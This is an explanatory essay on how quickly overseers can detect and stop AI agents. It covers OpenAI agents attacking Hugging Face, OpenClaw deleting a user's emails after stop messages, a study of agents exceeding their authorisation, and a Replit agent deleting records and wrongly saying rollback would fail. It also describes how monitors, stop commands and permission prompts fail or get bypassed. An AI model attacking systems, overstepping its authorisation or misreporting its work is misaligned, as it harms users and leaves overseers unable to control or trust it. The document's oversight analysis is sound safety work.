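Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported more than 17,000 recorded events in the attack. The company's later technical timeline, quoted at length in Bruce Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), raised the count to about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. That averages about 163 actions an hour over almost 108 hours. At that rate, a team that took 30 minutes to respond would have let through about 80 actions.

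The average understates how fast the agents acted at their busiest. According to noze, 7,677 of the actions fell on 11 July, the day the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. That is about 320 an hour. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents were inside those systems for only about two and a half of the four and a half days. Hugging Face also counted only the actions it could recover from logs, so the true number may be higher.

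These figures combine the actions of many agents, although Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent". An independent investigation found that roughly 700 agents attacked the company, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged messages. If the recovered actions belonged to those 700, each agent took about 25 of them on average. Someone watching one agent would have seen only infrequent actions, and would have had to watch all the agents together to see the full rate of 163 actions an hour.

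Hugging Face said that most of the actions "failed" and "went nowhere" (Fortune, 2026). Nearly all of the damage came from a small number of steps, so multiplying 80 actions by an average harm would be misleading.

The actions are better treated as attempts. Suppose each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of achieving something harmful. The chance of at least one success is then about 8% over 82 attempts and 15% over 163. Over 900 attempts, which take roughly five and a half hours at the average rate, it is 59%. The risk probably climbs faster in practice, because real attempts are not independent: agents learn from their failures and from each other.

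Failed attempts also slow down the people trying to understand what is happening. The forum user skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's explanation that the successful path was hidden among thousands of failed ones. Hugging Face used AI models to read the action log afterwards, and says this took hours instead of the usual days.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

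OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) set out a new rule for the most severe alerts from the company's automated monitors. The people on call must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false.

The company's technical report on the incident adds an earlier 30-minute period, within which OpenAI aims to notify staff after a monitor detects concerning activity. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after detection without anyone breaking the rule or missing the target. That would allow about 163 actions at the average rate of the Hugging Face attack, or about 320 at the rate of 11 July. Any time before detection would add to that hour.

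The rule's main strength is that it settles what happens when the people on call are unsure. Somebody has to make the case for continuing expensive work, rather than for stopping it, as is usual. In June, the on-call staff had traced the alert to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. They could hardly have shown that the alert was false, so the new rule would have required them to pause the evaluation, provided OpenAI had classed the alert among the most severe.

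Such a rule will also stop harmless work. Suppose a company gets 20 severe alerts a month, of which one is real, and its staff can clear 15 of the 19 false ones within half an hour. The rule will then wrongly pause four jobs a month. Pausing first and investigating afterwards would wrongly pause all 19, but it would stop the real incident half an hour sooner. Pausing first is therefore better if half an hour of one real incident does more damage than 15 short, unnecessary pauses. That is almost certainly the case if the agent is collecting another company's passwords, but probably not if it is mislabelling files.

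A false stop does less harm when the work can easily resume. In a monitoring system that OpenAI built for long-running sessions, the monitor can pause the agent and alert the user, who lets it continue if the alarm was false. Because a false alarm delays the user by only a few minutes, the monitor can be fairly sensitive. Mistakenly stopping a large training run may be much more disruptive. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, OpenAI has not published how many false alerts have led to interventions, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation with real numbers.

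False alarms also affect the people who answer them, because someone who has cleared 19 alerts in a row will expect the twentieth to be false too. OpenAI's technical report calls for a conclusive finding that the alert is false, which is a sensible guard against hasty clearances. But the people on call, who may be working in the middle of the night, decide for themselves what is conclusive.

The new arrangements worked poorly in an early test on 20 September, when an internal OpenAI model reached an outside chatbot during a training run. The monitor detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as staff had expected it to. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI said the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been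 stopped". If this was one of the most severe alerts, the response took about five times as long as the rule allows. Reviewers have less reason to stop a run themselves if they believe software will do it, so a company can respond more slowly with an automatic stop that fails than with none.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for stopping AI models across the company's research computers, and says the system will halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent test of this figure. Even if the figure is accurate, it covers only the last part of the delay and adds about 1% to the hour that the two 30-minute periods allow. Larger reductions have to come from understanding the problem and deciding what to do more quickly. OpenAI says it is working on ending evaluations automatically when nobody answers a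 page, and that it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems.

### Checking before or after

A check that runs before an action takes effect removes the detection delay for every harmful action it catches, but it also delays every harmless one. If an agent makes a tool call every 20 seconds, a two-second automated check on each call adds 6 minutes to an hour's work. A person who takes 15 seconds per call adds 45 minutes, even if she responds to each one immediately. Reviewing actions afterwards doesn't slow the agent, but each mistake goes uncorrected until somebody finds it.

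In the formula H = r × h × τ, a check beforehand lowers r, the rate at which harmful actions get through, and a quicker review afterwards lowers τ, the delay before detection. Anthropic's monitor blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its trial. If harm builds up steadily, blocking the same share of wrong invoices would reduce the damage as much as cutting the three-hour delay to 20 minutes. Doing both would reduce the damage from £600 to about £7.

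Whether an advance check is worthwhile depends on how much a mistake would cost to repair later. Suppose a check costs 5p in computing and waiting time, one action in 2,000 is harmful, and the check catches 89% of those. The company then pays about £112 for each harmful action it prevents. Checking afterwards is cheaper if later review would find the mistake anyway and repairing it costs £20, but the advance check is well worth £112 if the mistake would lose the customer database.

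The same reasoning supports checking only some actions in advance. In the "auto-review" mode of OpenAI's coding agent, a second model examines tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, and blocks a risky one or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the Hugging Face runs it tested. However, OpenAI already knew those runs had gone wrong, and the result doesn't show how often the reviewing model would interrupt harmless work.

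Checking actions one at a time can miss a harmful combination, which is how the programmer came to approve three reasonable requests and lose her wholesale customers. Someone who reviews the whole record later can see the combination, but by then it may be too late. OpenAI's monitor for long sessions follows the agent's whole course of action during the work, so it can pause the agent after the second worrying step and before the third.

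A company can also create time for review by delaying an action's effect. If outgoing emails wait in a queue for half an hour, or deleted records stay recoverable for a week, a reviewer who checks the agent's actions afterwards can still cancel the emails or restore the records. The agent carries on with other tasks in the meantime. This doesn't work when the agent needs the result straight away, such as the output of a test it has run.

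Monitoring agents while they work takes additional computing power. OpenAI's expanded monitoring uses compute equal to "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored", according to the company's figure in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (inference is the computing a model does when it produces output). Monitoring five agents this way takes about as much compute as running a sixth.

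### When incidents come to light

News reports often give only the date a company announced an incident, which readers can easily mistake for the date the company discovered it. The table lists both dates for three incidents in 2026.

| Incident | Act | Detection | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face: by 13 July; OpenAI: 19 July | By 21 July | Hugging Face: 16 July; OpenAI: 21 July |
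| OpenAI model reaches an outside chatbot | 20 September | 20 September, by OpenAI's monitor | Unknown | Late September |
| OpenAI agent writes scripts to copy outgoing email | Some weeks before 18 November | Unknown | None needed, as the agent never ran the scripts | 18 November |

Hugging Face announced the break-in three days before OpenAI's monitoring first flagged unusual activity. That alert came a little over eight days after the agents got into Hugging Face, and OpenAI staff did not connect it to the break-in until the following day. By then Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access and investigated. A developer's delay matters less when the victim notices first, but a smaller company might not have noticed, in which case it could not have responded until somebody told it.

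The email case shows that a publication date is weak evidence of when a company detected an incident. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI disclosed the event on 18 November, a few weeks after it happened. OpenAI may have caught the scripts within seconds and spent those weeks investigating, or it may have found them in a review shortly before the announcement.

### Whether detection has become faster

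By the end of November 2026, there were signs of faster responses but hardly any measurements. On 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between OpenAI's alert and staff starting to stop the runs. On 20 September, it took about two and a half hours. Two cases can't establish a trend, and the September one was much simpler, with one training run to stop and no break-in at another company to investigate. Both figures also start from the alert, so they exclude the time it took to detect the problem.

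Detection has probably improved at OpenAI, because the company now monitors work that it previously did not. Its monitors of agents' reasoning did not run on the July evaluations. OpenAI says that the system it had deployed by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That would have been ample time even with two 30-minute periods. However, OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour, so they should be good at detecting this incident, but the next one may look different.

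After a break-in that unfolded over a weekend, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages somebody within minutes on any day. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), a Reuters report, describes banks that are improving their ability to spot and stop harmful activity by their own agents. Neither example comes with figures for how long detection takes. Some of the banks also limit how long an agent can keep working. This caps τ even if nobody notices anything, because an agent that has to stop after an hour can do at most an hour's damage before somebody restarts it.

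The number of alerts may be growing faster than the capacity to understand them. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. At half an hour each, 20,000 incidents would take 10,000 hours, or about five years for one person working full time. Automated triage can shorten the queue, as it did for Hugging Face, but the delay then depends on how well the software ranks the alerts.

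Even good records of incidents could make detection look faster than it is. Suppose agents misbehave ten times a month, and people always find half of the cases within a day and the other half after six months. In December, a researcher would know about all ten cases from January but only the five quick discoveries from July and each month since. The average delay would seem to have fallen from about three months to a day or less, though nothing had changed. A fairer comparison would use the share of each month's incidents that people found within, say, a week, and would wait until the slow discoveries had come in.

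A company can avoid this problem by staging events and timing the response, since it then knows when each one began. OpenAI says it is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work. Response times from such drills would be better evidence than any of the incidents above, especially if the people on call didn't know which alerts were drills.

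## Why stopping an agent or undoing its actions can fail

Staff who detect a problem quickly and decide correctly still need a working way to stop the agent. Some stop mechanisms depend on the agent's cooperation, and others stop the agent but not the processes it has started elsewhere. If the stop comes late, someone also has to undo the damage, which may be slow or impossible.

### Instructions and enforced limits

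The programmer can tell her billing agent not to touch the customer records, or she can give it a database account that has no permission to change them. If she tells the agent, the harness adds her instruction to the text the model reads, and the instruction protects the records only if the model takes it into account when choosing its next action. The model may misread the instruction, give more weight to another one, or no longer have it in its working memory. Withholding the permission is an enforced limit, because the database refuses a deletion request regardless of what the model has read or concluded.

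A user can send an agent a message asking it to stop, which works only if the model complies. Revoking the agent's credentials or terminating its process (ending the running program) works whether or not the model complies. In a chat window, it can be hard to tell which kind of stop one is using. Some harnesses end the run themselves when they detect the word "stop". Others pass the word to the model like any other message, and the model may not receive it until the current task is finished.

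### The OpenClaw case

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete. Willison (2026) reproduces her account. She told the agent "don't action until I tell you to", which had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the agent's software condenses older text to make room in the model's working memory. The agent started deleting emails, and Yue believes it had lost her instruction during compaction.

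At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands to clear out old mail. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports that she terminated the agent there.

The lost instruction is a plausible but unproven cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying that she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and might have missed something. According to SmarterArticles (2026), in *AI Agents Overstep One in Five*, when she asked the agent whether it remembered being told to wait for her approval, it replied that it did and that it had violated the rule. This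 reply is very weak evidence that the agent had remembered the instruction before she asked, because her question mentioned it.

OpenClaw had a stop command that bypassed the model. *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the command's earlier triggers were "/stop" or a single word such as "stop", "abort" or "wait". None of Yue's four messages matched these triggers, so the harness probably passed them to the model as ordinary text. Typing only "stop" might well have worked.

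The next release, OpenClaw (2026), added "stop openclaw", "do not do that" and stop words in several other languages to the list. Yue had sent both of those English phrases, though the release notes don't mention her. A longer list helps, but a frightened user still has to happen to type one of its phrases. The matching also has to stay strict, or a request to stop a newsletter would halt the agent. A stop button on the phone would avoid the problem.

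An enforced limit would have protected the inbox even after the agent lost its instruction. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (2026), documentation from two days before Yue's post, describes a control that lets a command run only if the user's policy and a list of permitted commands both allow it and, where required, the user approves it. It is unclear how Yue had configured this control. According to a later version of the page, OpenClaw runs commands without approval prompts by default, and users have to tighten this setting themselves.

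### How often agents exceed their instructions

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how well agents follow instructions when nothing enforces them. They developed 286 tasks, in areas such as office work, travel and finance, from 44 documented cases in which an agent did more than its user had authorised. For each task, they specified in advance which actions would exceed the user's authorisation. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, but has not authorised it to post there from the user's account.

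Each of the 286 tasks was run with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. The test environment deliberately left the unauthorised actions possible, but the agent could always finish the task without them. Another AI model judged from the full record of each run whether the agent had taken any of the listed actions, and a human reviewer agreed with it in 97 of 100 sampled runs.

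Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, reasoning effort and harness to 26.6% for the worst. Raising reasoning effort from low to high barely changed the overall rate (19.3% to 19.1%). In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped 23.5% of the time under ordinary pressures, such as a vague request or a tempting item next to the one they were asked to handle, compared with 17.6% when someone had planted malicious text for them to find.

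The agent took an unauthorised action in 19.1% of the runs in which it completed its task. An overseer who checks only whether the task was completed would therefore miss most of the unauthorised actions.

Zhang and colleagues go too far when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. They built the tasks from situations in which agents had already overstepped, and ordinary work is probably less tempting. However, they may have missed some violations because they counted only the actions they had listed in advance. They also limited each run to five minutes and 35 turns, so the study provides little evidence about instructions that drop out of memory during a long session. They did not test OpenClaw.

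Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may have helped, but the agents that asked may have been more careful anyway. The "user" was another AI model, which refused any unauthorised action the agent proposed and was not subject to fatigue. The testers in Anthropic's trial approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown, so asking would probably protect human users less.

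Enforced limits cannot entirely replace instructions, because software can enforce only distinctions that somebody has defined. In one run, the user had asked the AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some shows. It also included the venue, city and ticket tier, which the human reviewer considered unauthorised and the AI judge did not. It would be hard to write a permission that settles such a case in advance. A permission can easily stop an agent from deleting email, however, so enforced limits are best used for actions that would be difficult or impossible to undo.

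### Undoing what an agent has done

An action is reversible if somebody can restore the earlier state in time and without unacceptable expense or effort. This depends more on the circumstances than on the action. Deleting a file, for example, is a minor nuisance unless it was the only copy, in which case the loss is permanent.

In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted an investor's records during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the live system. The freeze evidently relied on instructions, since the agent could still change the database. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told the investor, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback (restoring an earlier saved version) would not work. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin recalls being told that every version of the database was gone. He tried the rollback anyway, and it recovered the data.

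Replit's own documentation stated that a rollback covers database changes, as The Stack pointed out. Lemkin told Fortune that in hindsight he would have challenged the agent's claim that the deletion could not be undone. If he had believed it and given up, a recoverable deletion would have become permanent. Wrongly telling a user that a deletion is easy to reverse could be worse, because the user is then more likely to approve it. Overseers should therefore find out what they can undo before they need to, and from a source other than the agent.

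The Stack also doubted that part of a quickly built test project should be called a "production database". That is a fair point about the stakes, but a rollback would have worked the same way for a real business.

Undoing an agent's actions can cause other losses. A Replit rollback discards everything that happened after the chosen save point, including good work. If a shop takes 10 orders an hour and restores its midnight backup after a deletion at 3 p.m., it loses 150 orders unless it has recorded them elsewhere. Replit's rollback also resets the conversation with the agent, so anyone who wants to investigate needs to save a copy first. Restoring a database also can't recall an email that a customer has already read, though the shop can send a correction or refund a late fee.

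In *Remediation*, Vanlightly cites the Replit case and one in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted a user's files. Both agents failed to repair the damage they had caused. He concludes that recovery needs to be designed in its own right. This seems correct, because an agent trying to fix its own damage may still be acting on the false beliefs that led to it.

After the deletion, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between the agents' development database and the live one. He also promised a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Both are enforced limits that reduce the need for a rollback.

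Even a reversible action can take a long time to reverse. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, let its Kiro coding agent change a system that customers used. The agent chose to delete and recreate the system's environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The newspaper's sources said Kiro had the same permissions as the engineers and no second person had to approve the change.

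Amazon disputes that AI caused the interruption. It attributes it to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers asked about it. Amazon calls the interruption brief but does not give its own figure for how long it lasted.

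Amazon's explanation may well be right, but it describes a failure of control. Kiro asks for authorisation before acting by default, and Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The system enforced a limit, but somebody had set it too wide, and the agent inherited the engineer's permissions. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which helps only if the reviewer checks the change properly.

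### When one stop is not enough

Even on one computer, stopping an agent can involve several steps. In a February release, OpenClaw (2026) changed its reset command so that it first aborts runs in progress and clears queued work. If a run doesn't stop in time, the reset fails and the user gets an error.

Stopping an agent may not stop the work it has already delegated or scheduled. For example, a programmer might end her billing agent's process at noon. If it has already asked two other agents to send reminders and add late fees, they will carry on because they run as separate processes with their own instructions. Emails scheduled for the evening will also go out unless she cancels them.

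Credentials can outlast the agent too. Many services check a password once and then issue a token, a temporary pass that they accept until it expires. Changing the password may not cancel tokens already in use. If the tokens last an hour and the programmer changes the password at a random moment, the other agents have an average of 30 minutes of access left. At 40 wrong invoices an hour, that means 20 more, or about two if the tokens last five minutes. The service could also block revoked tokens immediately by checking every request against a list of them, but this adds a step to each request.

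It often makes sense for a programmer to revoke shared credentials before searching for processes to end, because this also cuts off any forgotten agents that use them. It doesn't cut off an agent with its own credentials, so she also needs a list of all agents and what each can access. That list has to come from the systems that start agents and issue credentials, not from the agent she is trying to stop.

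Stopping an agent can also cause damage if it interrupts a change halfway through. Suppose the agent is moving customer records to a new database, deleting each batch from the old one before writing it to the new one. If the agent is stopped between the two steps, a batch is lost. Databases can prevent this by grouping steps into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. A change that spans a database, an email service and a bank usually lacks this protection.

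Finally, other services may depend on the agent. If the shop's checkout page gets its delivery prices from an agent, stopping the agent also stops sales. Staff who know this will hesitate to stop it. A simple fallback, such as yesterday's price list, makes stopping the agent less disruptive, so staff can decide to do it more easily. A company can also shut its agents down in stages, as OpenAI did in July 2026, but some agents then keep working longer.

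### A correction that made matters worse

Knight Capital, a US brokerage firm, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because of a software fault that took about 45 minutes to stop. The faulty program followed fixed rules for splitting up customers' orders and sending them to the market, and no AI agent was involved. But Knight's staff had to intervene in a fast system whose state they misunderstood, which can easily happen to people overseeing agents too.

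According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, a technician installed new code on only seven of the program's eight servers. The eighth still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched this function on. When orders with the setting arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, while the eighth ran the old function. Because of a change in 2005, the function could no longer detect when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders.

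Knight's staff looked for the cause while the program kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. That code had kept the old function from running on those servers, so without it they too began sending orders endlessly. The mistake is understandable, since undoing the latest change is often a good first response to a new fault. By the time Knight stopped the program, 212 customer orders had turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The SEC does not estimate how much of the loss came from the attempted fix.

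Knight's monitoring systems did not help. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function by name, but Knight had not set these up as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The main monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened and fell behind when trading was heavy. It also did not display the limits that staff were supposed to check the figures against. The unwanted trades piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected this limit to the software that sent the orders, so exceeding it did not stop them.

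Disconnecting the program from the market would have stopped the trades even if no one understood the fault. It would also have interrupted customers' business and left Knight with the trades it had already made. But Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes, so disconnecting quickly would almost certainly have been cheaper. The SEC's list of Knight's violations includes the lack of clear guidance for technical staff on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

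An overseer who rewrites an agent's instructions while it works takes a similar risk. Suppose the billing agent starts sending wrong invoices the day after the programmer updates its instructions, and she restores the previous version. If the update had added the rule that wholesale customers pay by annual contract, the agent will now bill those customers wrongly too. Stopping the agent first gives her time to check whether the update caused the errors.

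### What a dependable stop requires

These cases suggest several requirements for a stop, each of which a company can test on a copy of its system.

| Requirement | How to test it |
|---|---|
| It works without the model's cooperation | Instruct a test agent to ignore all requests to stop, then stop it |
| The person on duty can reach it | Hold a drill at night, using only a phone |
| It covers other agents, queued work and credentials | After the stop, look for new actions in the logs of every service the agent could use |
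| It leaves the system in a usable state | Stop the agent halfway through a large change and inspect the result |
| Staff know when to use it | Stage a fault without revealing its cause, and time the decision |
| Somebody can restore what was lost | Rebuild the database from a backup that the agent cannot reach, and compare it with the original |

The stop should also work when the overseer's connection fails. One way is to make the agent's access expire every few minutes unless a separate control system renews it. The agent then loses access if nobody can get a message through, but a fault in the control system will also interrupt harmless work.

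When a fault spreads as fast as Knight's did, staff need a limit that stops the system automatically. Knight already had a limit that shut down some of its other trading when losses passed a set amount.

Tests of a stop command need to resemble real use. Yue's agent followed her instruction on a test inbox and apparently failed to do so only when a much larger inbox triggered compaction. A stop command that works on an agent's first action may likewise fail several hours later, when the agent has a long history and other agents are working for it. Tests should measure the time from the decision to stop until the last action recorded by an outside service, and not rely on a message that the agent has stopped.

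A few successful drills don't show that a stop is reliable. If it works in all of 20 independent drills, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). It takes about 300 successes in a row to show that the rate is below 1%. Companies can automate most of the technical tests and run them that often, but not the drills that involve waking people up. Some legislators have proposed requiring a shutdown capability, and such a law would give much more assurance if it also required results from such tests.

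Testing existing controls can fail to reveal that one is missing. When Knight first assessed its safeguards, it mostly listed the ones it had and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. Starting from possible failures would have been more likely to reveal the missing control.

Tests can also cause harm. In October 2011, Knight ran a disaster recovery test over a weekend, and on Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using the test data to generate prices. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. A company that rehearses stopping its agents therefore needs to check afterward that the test data has been removed and normal permissions have been restored.

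## Oversight on paper and oversight in use

A company can test all its controls and still have little protection if people switch them off in daily work. Claude Code's permission checks are an unusually well-documented example because Anthropic has published figures on how users configure them.

### Bypassed checks and standing approvals

According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions in mid-2026 started in a mode that skips permission prompts. 62% of users had at some point used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything the user can do on a computer. Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5% had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance.

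These figures measure different things. Someone who clicked once, months ago, is counted in the 62%, so that figure is weak evidence of how people usually work. The 25% is a share of sessions, and a minority of heavy users could account for most of those sessions.

A standing rule typically specifies how a command begins, and any command that begins that way then runs without a prompt. If the programmer approves a command that lists recently changed files, the agent can do little else with it. But she may also approve everything that starts with "python", only to stop the prompts that appear whenever the agent runs her tests. The agent can then run any Python program, including one that deletes the customer database or sends it to a stranger.

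Rules this broad are common. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which it considers essentially equivalent. It is unclear whether these percentages cover all active command-line users or only those with rules, so the share of all active command-line users who have approved practically everything could be about 48% or about 24%.

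Even a narrow rule can permit more than it seems to. Suppose the programmer lets the agent edit files in the billing folder and run the one command that starts her tests. The agent can then write any code into a test file and run it with the approved command, so two permissions that are reasonable on their own together allow almost anything.

Settings like these greatly reduce how many dangerous commands a human check can catch. Suppose a quarter of all dangerous commands occur in sessions without prompts, and standing rules cover half of the rest. If users refuse 13.6% of the dangerous commands they see, as the testers did in Anthropic's trial, they stop about 5% of the total (0.75 × 0.5 × 0.136). The real figure could be higher or lower, since nobody has published what share of dangerous commands the rules cover, and people may bypass prompts mostly in test environments where little can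 go wrong.

Although the check works badly, users who switch it off lose the chance to refuse the occasional command they would have recognised as dangerous, and nothing replaces the check unless they turn on an automated monitor. The exception is a user who would have approved everything, who loses only the interruptions.

Auto mode partly solves this problem by suspending the broadest rules, which would otherwise let commands skip the monitor. These rules stay in the user's settings, though, and apply again when she switches to another mode. Narrower rules still take effect before the monitor checks a command.

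### Why people switch safeguards off

A permission prompt can delay an agent for much longer than it takes to answer. Suppose an agent works for 10 minutes before each prompt, and the programmer, while doing other work, checks its window every 20 minutes. The agent then spends half its time waiting. If she sets a standing rule that approves the requests automatically, the agent no longer has to wait, and usually nothing bad happens.

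Customers also buy agents because they work unattended. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that effective oversight can be expensive and can undermine autonomy, an agent's main attraction. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly on output, reporting that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more code changes. Somebody also has to review those extra changes. The most productive teams may have adopted auto mode first, but the figure will still appeal to a manager choosing a default.

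A strict check that people bypass may protect them less than a milder one they leave on. According to Anthropic, frequent prompts were pushing engineers at Gusto towards bypassing checks entirely, and Gusto adopted auto mode to stop this.

People can see what it costs to stop an agent, but not the harm that stopping it prevents. Suppose each stop costs a shop £500 in delayed work, and one in ten prevents £20,000 of damage. Ten stops then cost £5,000 and save £20,000. But nine times out of ten, the person who stopped the agent has cost the shop £500 for no benefit. Even the tenth time, she may struggle to prove that anything would have gone wrong. If her manager judges every stop by its result, she will learn not to stop the agent until she can prove something is wrong.

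Companies that build AI models often relax safeguards for their own staff. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which developers design to comply with any request and often use for internal research. Staff can also give an internal model powers that no customer's chatbot has, such as starting training runs. Some of this is reasonable, since researchers cannot measure a model's most dangerous abilities if it refuses to use them. That justifies removing refusals, but it does not justify removing monitoring, which OpenAI's July evaluations also lacked.

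### Drift and the normalisation of deviance

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how such pressures act on organisations. He pictured everyday work as moving within a space bounded by financial failure, unbearable workload and accidents. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to work, and both tend to move the work towards accidents. People notice costs and effort every day, but they often don't know where the accident boundary is until they cross it.

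Rasmussen thought drift was especially likely in systems with several layers of protection, because removing one layer usually has no visible effect. An engineer might bypass permission prompts because the company has good backups, while a colleague keeps fewer backups because the agents ask permission before they delete anything. Both decisions are sensible given what each person knows, but together they leave the data unprotected.

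The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a similar process at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals that hot gas was not supposed to damage. From 1981, engineers found damage after some flights. They analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable, so the flights continued. Each safe return made the next damaged seal seem more normal. On a cold morning in January 1986, the seals failed and the seven astronauts aboard Challenger died. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. She had expected to find managers knowingly breaking rules, but found that people had mostly followed them.

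Rasmussen's account fits Claude Code's users fairly well, because they can save effort and get more done with fewer prompts, and those who bypass prompts usually see no harm. The share of users with standing rules was also growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. However, people accumulate settings in any program they keep using, and no other usage figure shows a trend. Abandoning a procedure does not always make an accident more likely, and a user who replaces her own review with a monitor that blocks far more of the dangerous commands is probably safer.

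Vaughan's concept fits individual users less well. It describes a group that sees warning signs and repeatedly reinterprets them as acceptable, whereas a programmer who clicks "don't ask again" may never have had a warning. The concept is more relevant to people who see an alert and decide to carry on, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June 2026. But one such decision does not establish normalisation, which would require evidence that staff had become more tolerant of such alerts because earlier ones had seemed harmless.

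Both accounts also draw heavily on disasters, and drift is easier to see in hindsight. Many organisations relax a rule and never have an accident, but few people study those cases.

Rasmussen recommended making the boundary visible to the people who work near it, rather than just telling them to be careful. Similarly, a company could publish the share of agent sessions that ran without checks every month. It can also take the choice away from tired users, since Anthropic lets administrators set the default mode for everyone in an organisation.

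### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

A legal duty can counter these pressures by making it expensive to neglect oversight. The current text of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider, which supplies the system, can build oversight measures into it or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

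The provider must enable the people who oversee the system to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what it can and cannot do, monitor it and notice anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

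When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement in areas such as policing and border control.

These requirements cover much of what Sterz and colleagues say an overseer needs, including knowledge of the system and power over it. They don't address whether her employer rewards her for leaving the system running, and they don't limit how long an intervention may take. The reference to a safe state is useful because a stop that lost customer records partway through a transfer would presumably not satisfy it.

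Making people aware of automation bias is a weak safeguard because, in the research Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, telling them to be careful did not remove the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for reducing this bias unevenly between providers and deployers.

A separate provision, Article 26, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor the system, and to suspend it when certain risks arise. Deployers must also follow the instructions for use, and the article mentions their freedom to organise their own resources for "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That wording suggests that they have to implement those measures, though it leaves them a lot of room over how. Gardhouse and colleagues, however, argue that they do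 not have to.

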